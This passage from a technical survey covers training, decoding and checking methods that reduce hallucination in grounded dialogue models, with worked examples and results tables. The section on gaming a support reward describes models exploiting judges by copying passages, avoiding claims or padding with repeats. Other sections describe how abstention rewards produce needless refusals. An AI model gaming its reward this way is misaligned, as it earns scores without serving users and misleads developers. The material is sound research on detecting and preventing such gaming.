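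4. Train the grounded model on pairs of supported and unsupported questions, giving equal weight to DPO and cross-entropy.

The table compares the model after step 1 with the model after step 4. A program turns each question into a statement, and AlignScore then measures how well the statement is supported. GPT-4 also compares the two models' questions for faithfulness.

| Dataset | AlignScore before DPO | After DPO | GPT-4 prefers DPO | Tie | GPT-4 prefers no DPO |
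|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qulac | 79.1 | 81.7 | 28.9% | 50.6% | 20.6% |
| ClariQ | 51.3 | 52.4 | 28.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| PaQa | 43.4 | 45.8 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 33.4% |
| CAmbigNQ | 47.6 | 50.0 | 16.3% | 72.2% | 11.5% |

The gains were consistent but small. GPT-4's preference for DPO was statistically significant on every dataset except PaQa. Kebir and colleagues write that DPO sometimes won more than twice as often as it lost, but the largest ratio they report is about 1.4. Similarity to the reference questions fell slightly on all four datasets, so a developer relying on that measure would have rejected the more faithful model.

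DPO can reduce faithfulness if the unsupported examples are poorly chosen. When the noise came from the original Llama model instead of the query-only copy, AlignScore on ClariQ was 50.8, lower than without DPO. Noise from the query-only copy can also differ from the supported reply in ways other than support. For a query about angular cheilitis, a skin condition, the sample at $\alpha = 0.7$ was "What works to treat this", which is hardly a clarifying question. Pairs like this may teach the model what a clarifying question looks like as well as how to stay within the passages.

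The experiment used no human raters and covered single clarifying questions rather than informative replies. It shows that preference training can work in conversation, but not how much it would reduce invented facts or hobbies.

### Reinforcement learning with a support judge

DPO pairs can become outdated as the model changes, whereas reinforcement learning scores new replies throughout training. Those replies also continue the model's own words, so this training avoids the mismatch behind exposure bias. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. It samples several replies to the same input, has a judge score them, and compares each score $R_i$ with the group's mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $s$:

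$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the reply's advantage. Training makes the tokens of a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the bot surfs, and the model writes four replies. The judge scores each reply by the fraction of its claims that the surfing passage supports, ignoring honest remarks about being a bot.

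| Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| I'm a bot, so I can't surf, but surfers ride a wave's forward or deep face, usually towards the shore. | 1 | +1.41 |
| Surfers ride the forward face of a wave. It's the best feeling in the world! | 0.5 | 0 |
| Waves usually carry surfers towards the shore, and sharks never come that close. | 0.5 | 0 |
| I've surfed for ten years and never seen a shark. | 0 | −1.41 |

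The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the best reply's advantage is 0.5/0.354, or 1.41.

The update limits how far one group can move the model. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The model maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in the best reply had probability 0.30, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.36. For a token in the worst reply with the same starting probability, lowering it improves the objective only down to 0.24.

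The example also shows weaknesses. The dangerous claim about sharks gets the same score as harmless enthusiasm, and neither half-supported reply is discouraged. If the scores had been 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, the half-supported reply would have had an advantage of 1.73, more than the fully supported reply gets in the table. Training would have made its invented half more likely along with the rest. If all four replies had the same score, the model would learn nothing from the group.

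### When rewarding correct answers reduces faithfulness

Four studies from 2026 test such rewards on question answering or logic problems with supplied text, and none tests dialogue. In three of the studies, much of the evidence concerns the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. A system may hide these steps from the user, so more faithful reasoning doesn't guarantee a more faithful reply.

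In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO. One reward was the word overlap (F1) between the model's answer and the correct one. Another was this overlap plus the share of reasoning steps that a classifier judged supported. The table gives answer scores for questions that combine facts from several passages, and two language models' ratings of how many reasoning steps were faithful.

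| Model | Training | Answer F1 | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer reward | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and step rewards | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer reward | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer and step rewards | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
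| 8B | Answer reward | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and step rewards | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Rewarding correct answers alone made the 1.7B model far better at answering but less faithful in its reasoning. Faithfulness fell less in the 8B model and did not fall in the 4B model.

Faithfulness can drop because a model can reach the right answer through steps that the passages don't support. In one example, a model had to name the main airport of the city where a footballer's club is based. It answered correctly by using its own knowledge that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which none of the passages mentioned. In the human-labelled test set, 49.5% of responses with at least one unfaithful step still ended with the correct answer. That set contains only cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so the rate may not be typical.

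The step reward more than reversed the losses, but the judges' ratings may overstate its benefit. Qwen3.5-27B, which produced the Qwen ratings, also helped label the step classifier's training data, as did another Gemma 4 model. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what these judges accept.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that rewarding only the final answer can change how faithful a model's answers are to the passage. The average share of answers judged faithful fell from 90.1% to 81.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it rose from 66.2% to 77.3%, but the model's reasoning became less faithful.

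They also tested whether unfaithful reasoning matters when the answer is right. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on the unsupported steps, and these led the two models to unfaithful answers in 48.8% and 59.5% of cases. The researchers kept the most damaging of five questions for each case, so these rates reflect a deliberate attack rather than ordinary use. Still, the results suggest that a misreading that is harmless on one question can cause an error on another.

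### Two methods named FaithRL

Two of the studies propose different methods called FaithRL. The method from Nie and colleagues is for small reasoning models. If the answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, a support detector gives each reasoning sentence +1 or −1, before any penalties for repetition. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the model also writes a new continuation from the text before it, so GRPO can compare two responses that differ only from that point on.

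On five question-answering datasets, this raised the 1.5B DeepSeek model's average share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 79.8%, and its answer score from 44.9 to 62.3. For Qwen3-1.7B, faithfulness rose only from 90.1% to 91.5%, but answer-only training had lowered it by eight points. Most of the DeepSeek model's gain in faithfulness depended on the new continuations. Scoring sentences without them raised the share of faithful answers only to 67.2%.

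*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) also checks each step, but against the specific documents needed to answer the question, and uses the results to assign credit or blame to individual steps. Its strictest setting, which worked best, credits only the supported steps in a response with a positive advantage and blames only the unsupported steps in a response with a negative one.

This would solve one of the problems in the surfing example. If a half-supported reply had the highest score in its group, training would reinforce the sentence about waves but not the invented one.

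When Gui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. The method needs data that record which documents each answer requires. *Wizard of Wikipedia* records the sentence each wizard selected, but that sentence often supports only part of the reply.

### How the reward for abstaining sets the balance

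If a model is rewarded for correct answers and gets nothing for wrong answers or refusals, guessing is better than refusing whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model penalised only for unsupported answers can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The reward therefore has to assign a value to correct answers, wrong or unsupported answers, and refusals.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, measure the balance between answering and abstaining by giving models the same question with two different contexts. A faithful model should answer when the context contains the evidence and abstain when a key piece of it is missing. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, covers 39 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. For 34 of them, the average rate of answering without the evidence was higher than the average rate of abstaining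 with it (the paper's text gives 35).

Turning on reasoning often made models more likely to answer without sufficient evidence. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 27.9% of cases with reasoning off and 56.6% with it on, although Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 32.1% to 17.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one cause of the general bias towards answering may be training that rewards correct answers but treats abstention as an error.

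For their own training with GRPO, they use these rewards:

| Context | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

From these values, one can work out when the model should answer. Let $s$ be the probability that the context is sufficient, and $p$ the probability of answering correctly if it is. Answering earns $sp - (1-s)$ on average and abstaining earns $(1-s) - s$, so answering is better when

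$$s > \frac{2}{3+p}$$

The next table shows how this threshold changes with the reward, taking $p = 0.6$.

| Reward | Answer if $s$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Credit for correct answers only | 0 |
| The rewards above | 0.56 |
| Wrong answers with sufficient context also get −1 | 0.63 |
| Abstaining with sufficient context gets 0 instead of −1 | 0.77 |

A developer can therefore make the same model bolder or more cautious by changing one number.

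The mixture of training examples also affects how often the model answers or refuses. If the model cannot distinguish sufficient from insufficient context, its best estimate of $s$ is the share of training examples with sufficient context. Under the original rewards, it would answer everything if that share were 75% and refuse everything if it were 50%. Zhang and colleagues varied the mixture and found that more answerable examples led to more unsupported answers, while more unanswerable ones led to more needless refusals.

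The model can also learn a shortcut if the two kinds of example come from different sources. The table gives error rates, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts, while single-hop questions require only one.

| Training examples | Multi-hop, unsupported answers | Multi-hop, needless refusals | Single-hop, unsupported answers | Single-hop, needless refusals |
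|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Insufficient multi-hop, sufficient single-hop | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

With mismatched sources, the model learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the evidence. The same could happen in dialogue if most of the unanswerable examples were personal questions. The developer should include pairs of conversations with the same user question, one with a passage that answers it and one with a passage that does not.

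Gui and colleagues set the values from the model's own record before training. If it was right at rate $x_0$ and wrong at rate $y_0$, a right response earns $y_0$, a wrong one earns $-x_0$ and a needless refusal earns 0. Abstaining counts as right when the evidence is missing. On a question that the documents can answer, attempting an answer pays off only if the chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

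With the starting rates on the dataset used for training, this threshold would be 62% for Llama 3.1 8B and 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen2.5-7B, the more accurate model, would need higher confidence before answering.

The next table shows percentages averaged over three datasets. A response counts as wrong if it gives an incorrect answer or any answer to an unanswerable question, so these rates do not directly measure whether every claim is supported.

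| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 80.7 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FaithRL | 82.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

Compared with GRPO, FaithRL halved Qwen's wrong responses but more than tripled its needless refusals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. Llama also refused more often with FaithRL than with GRPO, but it gave more right responses.

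### How a model can game a support reward

Besides refusing needlessly, a model can score well without being useful by copying the passage, since any competent judge will find that a passage supports its own sentences. Control codes already led models to copy. A reward for support alone would give a model no reason to adapt the passage to the user's question, so a developer would also need to reward replies that fit the conversation.

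The scoring rule can also favour short replies. Suppose each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported. If the judge passes only fully supported replies, a reply with one claim passes 95% of the time and a reply with five claims passes 77% of the time. Scoring the share of supported claims removes this incentive, because the average is 95% in both cases. But a reply such as "Sounds good" has no claims, so the developer must choose a score for it. If that score is 1, the model can get the maximum score by never making a claim.

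Nie and colleagues encountered a similar problem in reasoning. Their model learned to write supported sentences that added nothing. To discourage this, they lowered the score of any supported sentence that was too similar to an earlier one. They subtracted 0.2 times the number of repeats so far, so the first repeat scores 0.8 instead of 1 and the fifth scores 0. Removing this penalty lowered the average share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing a separate penalty for repeated word sequences had a larger effect, lowering the share to 74.1%.

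More training cannot correct the judge's own errors. With a very small $\beta$, the best model under the objective at the start of this section is the starting model restricted to replies that the judge accepts, so the earlier calculation for filtering machine-written training replies applies here too. If 62% of the starting model's replies are unsupported and the judge has the same error rates as before, taken from Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 23% of the trained model's replies would be unsupported, even though the judge would accept all of them. In practice, the share could be higher or lower, because training may favour some kinds of accepted reply over others. If the judge tends to accept invented details in confident, formal wording, the model can learn to write that way.

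During training, a developer should periodically have people rate a sample of replies, and score the same replies with a judge from a different model family. If scores from the judge used in training keep rising while the human ratings level off or fall, the model is probably exploiting that judge. The developer can then use the failures people labelled to help retrain the judge.

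## Decoding, checking and revising replies at the time of use

Even a well-trained generator makes mistakes, and some developers can't retrain theirs. They can still change how the model chooses its words (decoding), or check and repair each reply before the user sees it. Changing the decoding requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, while checking a finished reply requires only its text.

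### Favouring the knowledge during decoding

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes two predictions for every token, one with the grounding knowledge in the input and one without. It then chooses the token from a combined distribution:

$$q(y_i) \propto \frac{p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, k)^{1+\alpha}}{p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. Larger values favour tokens that the knowledge makes more likely.

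Suppose a user asks when *Inception* came out. The document gives 2009, but the model learned 2010 in training. The calculation below uses $\alpha = 1$ and invented probabilities, and treats all tokens other than 2009 and 2010 as one.

| Token | With knowledge | Without knowledge | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (document) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40²/0.05 = 3.20 | 0.89 |
| 2010 (memory) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50²/0.80 = 0.31 | 0.09 |
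| All others | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10²/0.15 = 0.07 | 0.02 |

Greedy decoding would now choose 2009 instead of 2010. The reply becomes faithful but false, since the document is wrong about this film.

The rule does little to prevent invented hobbies. If "I" is equally likely to open the reply with and without the passage, its score is just its original probability, so the rule does not penalize it. The rule can also promote nonsense. A stray token with probability 0.01 with the knowledge and 0.00001 without it would score 10, above the supported token's 3.2. A developer can prevent this by first discarding tokens that are improbable even with the knowledge.

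In log form, the rule adds $\alpha$ times the pointwise mutual information between the token and the knowledge to the token's ordinary log-probability. Nandwani and colleagues use pointwise mutual information both to measure faithfulness and to guide decoding. They report more faithful replies than with standard decoding on several document-grounded dialogue datasets.

Tests on question answering are less encouraging. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares decoding methods on five tests in which the supplied text often conflicts with what the model learned in training. The table gives the unweighted average of the published F1 scores against the expected answers.

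| Model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | COIECD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 44.8 | 53.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.5 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 43.6 | 49.6 | 52.3 |

Context-aware decoding scored lower than ordinary decoding in 13 of the 15 comparisons, even though it was meant to resolve conflicts of this kind. COIECD and AdaCAD, which vary the strength of the correction from token to token, did better. The researchers who ran the comparison were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune context-aware decoding carefully. Still, a developer can't assume that a fixed $\alpha$ will help.

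Making two predictions per token roughly doubles the computation, although running them in parallel reduces the added delay. The rule can also make replies blunter, because when the passage makes a sympathetic phrase less likely, the rule lowers its probability further.

### Favouring the conversation instead

A passage can also mislead a model by containing more than the user asked for. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, therefore keep the knowledge in both predictions and remove almost all of the conversation from one of them, leaving only the user's latest message. They choose the token with the highest value of

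$$p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, k) - \lambda_i\, p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x^*, k)$$

where $x^*$ is the shortened history. The subtraction penalises words that the passage would prompt in any conversation. Suppose that a relevant word has probability 0.35 with the full history and 0.10 with the shortened one, and an irrelevant word has 0.40 and 0.50. With $\lambda_i = 0.3$, the relevant word wins by 0.32 to 0.25. The weight $\lambda_i$ shrinks by 70% with every token, so the method mainly affects how a reply begins.

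Yu and colleagues tested two Chinese language models on conversations about films, music and travel. Three people labelled each reply as factual, generic or spurious. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Decoding | Factual | Generic | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTXL (2.9 billion parameters) | Ordinary | 23.9 | 26.4 | 49.8 |
| CTXL | Causal-effect | 36.0 | 33.5 | 30.5 |
| GLM (10 billion parameters) | Ordinary | 46.1 | 20.2 | 39.0 |
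| GLM | Causal-effect | 61.7 | 21.0 | 17.3 |

The figures for GLM with ordinary decoding add up to 105%, so at least one is wrong, but the improvement is too large for that error to explain. The table's "factual" category also includes true statements that the passage does not support, so it is a looser standard than faithfulness.

The benefit was smaller in live conversation. When 50 people chatted with GLM and another 50 rated its replies, the average hallucination score fell from 0.226 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherence and informativeness fell by about 1% or less. In a separate online trial with over 300 participants, conversations lasted slightly longer with the new decoding, so it does not seem to have discouraged users.

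### Scoring a reply by how well it explains the passage

Noisy channel generation starts from Bayes' theorem:

$$p(y \mid x, k) = \frac{p(k \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x)}{p(k \mid x)} \;\propto\; p(k \mid x, y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The denominator drops out because it is the same for every reply. The channel model estimates how likely the passage is given the conversation and the reply. A second model estimates how likely the reply is given the conversation alone. A reply about the face of a wave makes the surfing passage much easier to reconstruct, but "Sounds fun!" doesn't help because it could follow any passage.

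If both models were perfect, multiplying their outputs would rank replies exactly as the original model does, including the unsupported replies that people like to write. The method can therefore help only by correcting modelling errors or by giving the channel model extra weight. Raising its output to the power $1+\alpha$ gives

$$p(k \mid x, y)^{1+\alpha}\, p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(y \mid x, k)^{1+\alpha}}{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

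This is the context-aware rule applied to whole replies. It rewards a reply for accounting for the passage but does not require the passage to support everything in the reply. The following log-probabilities are invented.

| Reply | Passage given the reply | Reply without the passage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds fun! | −60 | −5 | −65 |
| Surfers ride the forward or deep face of a wave. | −30 | −25 | −55 |
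| I love riding the forward or deep face of a wave. | −30 | −22 | −52 |

The method correctly rejects the empty reply. But it ranks the reply with the invented hobby above the faithful one, because both explain the passage equally well and crowdworkers often talk about themselves. Giving the channel model more weight would not change that order.

Daheim and colleagues apply the method in two ways. Re-ranking generates several complete replies with an ordinary grounded model and keeps the one with the best combined score. Online decoding applies the score to unfinished replies during beam search, using a channel model trained on replies cut off at random points.

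The table gives Q² scores for BART-Large when it is given the correct knowledge. In Persona-Chat, the knowledge is a short description of the speaker. In DSTC9 it comes from frequently asked questions, and in Doc2Dial it comes from public-service documents.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Re-ranking | Online decoding | Control codes | Codes and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
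| *Wizard of Wikipedia*, unseen topics | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| FaithDial | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| DSTC9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Doc2Dial | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The gains are consistent, and a small gain remained on DSTC9 when a retriever chose the knowledge. But Daheim and colleagues also used Q² to choose the weights. Q² ignores questions about "I", so it would miss the failure in the surfing example. They did not have people rate faithfulness.

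Part of the improvement came from copying. On FaithDial, online decoding raised word overlap (F1) with the passage from 69.9 to 77.6. But copying increased much less than with control codes. On Persona-Chat, the longest word sequence shared with the knowledge made up 33% of the reply for the ordinary model, at most 38% for the noisy channel at the weights tested, and 66% for control codes. Daheim and colleagues noticed that too much weight on the channel model made replies less fluent and coherent, while too much on the other model brought hallucinations back.

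Online decoding with a large beam took up to ten times as much computation as ordinary decoding. Re-ranking is the better choice for most systems because it is simpler and did at least as well on Q². A developer would still have to train a channel model and an ungrounded dialogue model, even if the generator stays unchanged. RHO's re-ranking is similar, but it traces facts through a graph rather than reconstructing text.

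### Drawing again until a reply passes

Rashkin and colleagues tried a simpler approach. They sampled a reply, tested it, and sampled again if it failed, up to ten times. A reply passed if it met the three criteria behind their control codes: no first person, high lexical precision, and entailment according to the NLI model.

On seen topics, this raised the share of GPT-2's replies classed as entailed from 34.2% to 71.4%. If each draw independently had a 34.2% chance of being entailed, ten draws would include an entailed reply more than 98% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because replies also had to pass the other two tests and because some conversations rarely produce an acceptable reply.

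The same NLI model selected the replies and scored them, so the score was bound to rise. Human ratings of T5's replies, on a scale from 1 to 5, are a better test.

| Method | Classed as entailed | Faithfulness (human) | Relevance (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 45.1% | 3.66 | 4.84 |
| Resampling | 74.7% | 4.14 | 4.77 |
| Control codes | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| Both | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.82 |

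Resampling made replies more faithful, with almost no loss of relevance. But adding it to control codes raised the classifier's score while lowering the human rating for faithfulness. Even a perfect classifier could choose only among the replies that the model tends to write, and this one can also select replies that it wrongly scores as faithful.

If each sampled reply has a 30% chance of passing the check, the system needs about three samples on average and sometimes as many as ten. Generating them in parallel shortens the delay but uses more computation. The system also can't display a reply word by word as the model writes it, since it might have to discard the whole reply.

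### Replacing unsupported names

When a reply is sound apart from one wrong name, discarding all of it is wasteful. Neural Path Hunter, from Dziri and colleagues, instead repairs replies that draw on a knowledge graph, in two steps:

1. A critic reads the conversation, the supplied facts and the reply, and flags suspect entities such as names and film titles. Its training examples are human replies in which a program had swapped an entity for another of the same type, or exchanged a fact's subject and object.
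2. The system blanks out each flagged entity. A language model uses the surrounding text to build a query for the gap, and the system fills it with the best-matching entity from the nearby part of the graph.

In one conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2's reply credits him with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. Neural Path Hunter replaces these with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

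The table gives human judgements of 200 replies from each of three generators, all of which the critic had flagged.

| Generator | Hallucinated before | Hallucinated after | Fluency before | Fluency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with graph facts | 97.5% | 56.5% | 92.5 | 88.5 |
| AdapterBot | 95.5% | 59.0% | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-2 trained on added knowledge | 97.0% | 58.5% | 91.5 | 86.0 |

The critic was nearly always right about these replies, yet more than half of them still contained a hallucination after the repair. In a separate test on 500 replies, the critic found only 61% of the hallucinated content that people had marked. If the system finds and repairs errors at these rates in ordinary use, it would remove only about a quarter of all hallucinations.

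The paper highlights a 20.35% relative improvement in FeQA, an automatic faithfulness score. This figure matches the average over the three generators. For the first generator alone, the score rose from 26.5 to 29.0, a 9% improvement.

The critic probably has most trouble with plausible mistakes. For *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) had people sort GPT-2's errors on the same corpus into eight types. The most common was an entity that resembles the right one but has no support in the graph. With greedy decoding, this type occurred in 10.9% of replies, about half of all hallucinated replies. Das and colleagues argue that the swaps in the critic's training data may not prepare it for such subtle errors, including wrong entities that do appear in the graph.

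Replacing a name also does not change the rest of the sentence. If a reply called *The Time Machine* Dahl's first book, replacing the title with *The BFG* would still leave an unsupported claim that the book was his first. A reply that invents a hobby may contain no name to replace. The method adds three small models to the system. Blanking out every entity to avoid relying on the critic made results worse than leaving the replies unchanged.

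### Checking and rewriting claim by claim

A general language model can revise any kind of claim, not only names, and it can work with ordinary text instead of a graph. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. Use the conversation to resolve words such as "they", then split the reply into claims.
2. Check each claim against all the knowledge together, so that two passages can jointly support it.
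3. Correct any claim that the knowledge contradicts, and remove any that it doesn't mention.
4. Check the revised reply again, including whether it still answers the user.

The last step matters because deletion can leave the user's question unanswered. In the original surfing reply, the third step would remove the claims about loving surfing and finding it exhilarating, leaving only the fact about the wave. The user had asked whether the other speaker surfs, so the rewriter should add that the speaker is a bot and can't surf. A checker that counts such a remark as unsupported would remove it.

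Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on Cho and colleagues' financial benchmark allow a rough estimate of the benefit of checking and rewriting. They imply that in 1,000 replies with 50 hallucinations, the checker would raise 42 correct alarms and 105 false ones. If rewriting fixed 80% of the hallucinations flagged but introduced an error into 5% of the faithful replies it changed, about 22 replies would contain hallucinations afterwards: 8 that the checker missed, 8 that the rewriter failed to fix and about 5 that were faithful before rewriting. The hallucination rate would fall from 5% to about 2%, a smaller drop than the checker's 84% recall might suggest.

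A different model should do the final check, because a model that misread the passage while rewriting may misread it the same way again. The process needs at least three model calls in sequence before the user sees anything. A developer can reduce the average delay by first running one quick check on the whole reply and splitting the reply into claims only if that check fails.

### Changing the model's internal activations

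Some recent methods use activations, the vectors that a model computes between its input and its output. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* introduces ProbeRAG, which uses them to detect conflicts between retrieved text and the model's stored knowledge. GPT-4o splits the text into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question. A small classifier, called a probe, predicts from the model's activations for each statement whether the statement contradicts the stored knowledge. The system then marks the conflicting statements for the generator.

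The probes were 80% to 89% accurate on the three question-answering benchmarks, even though their training data came from a different task. On the five tests used to compare decoding methods, ProbeRAG's average F1 was between 83 and 85 for all three models, far above the scores for decoding alone.

However, ProbeRAG requires training both the probe and the generator, which learns to attend more to the marked statements. Some of that training data came from the benchmark behind three of the five tests. On a version of SQuAD, which was not used in training, Llama's F1 rose only from 64.5 to 68.4. Splitting the text also requires an extra call to a large model. A probe for conflicts with memory would not detect an invented hobby, which contradicts nothing in the passage.

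Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, avoid both training and delay. Their method, designed mainly for models that describe images, compares a model's activations for about 3,000 pairs of truthful and hallucinated texts. It looks for directions in which the activations differ a lot within pairs but vary little among truthful texts. The method multiplies each direction by

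$$\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \lambda}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance among truthful texts, $\lambda$ is the average squared difference within pairs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\tau^2 = 4$ and $\alpha = 10$, a direction with $\lambda = 0.01$ keeps about 98% of its size, while one with $\lambda = 1$ keeps only 11%. The developer builds these factors into the model's weights once, so replies take no longer to generate.

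Ali and colleagues also tested the filter on FaithDial, using Dream 7B, a model that refines a whole reply over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The FaithDial critic flagged 85.9% of its replies before filtering and 75.4% afterwards. Their text gives different figures for the same critic, 92% and 74%, and reports a drop from 93% to 50% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies. Because the critic is known to miss many hallucinations, a system is not ready for use if the critic still flags about three quarters of its replies.

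The filter is also the same for every passage, so it can weaken general tendencies associated with hallucination but cannot check a particular fact. Some of its effect may come from the model including less in its output. In one image test, the filtered model mentioned 13% fewer objects.

### When to abstain

None of these methods can supply an answer that the knowledge doesn't contain. When the answer is missing, favouring the passage during decoding may even lead the model to give some other date or name from it. A system should therefore check whether the passage can answer the question before writing a reply. If it can't, the system can search again, say what the passage does cover or, if the question is personal, say that it is a bot.

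Abstaining also makes sense when every draw fails the checks, or when rewriting removes the part that answered the user. A reply that the checker has merely flagged is harder to judge. Let a supported reply be worth 1, abstaining 0 and an unsupported reply $-c$. Showing a reply with probability $s$ of being supported is better than abstaining when

$$s > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The next table applies Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates to the two hallucination rates from Cho and colleagues' work.

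| Hallucination rate before checking | Flagged replies that are supported | Unflagged replies that are supported |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 99.1% |
| 21.9% | 32% | 95.2% |

At the 5% rate, abstaining on every flagged reply would leave fewer than 1% of the remaining replies hallucinated, but it would refuse about one user in seven, usually when the reply was in fact supported. This is worthwhile only if $c$ is above about 2.5, which is surely true for the terms of a loan but perhaps not for film trivia. If an unsupported reply does 99 times as much harm as a supported one does good, a reply should be sent only if it is at least 99% likely to be supported. A system with the higher hallucination rate would then have to withhold even the replies that pass the check, so it would need a better generator or a human reviewer.

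The check should also exempt honest refusals. Otherwise the system may reject an "I don't know" and keep generating replies until an invented answer passes.
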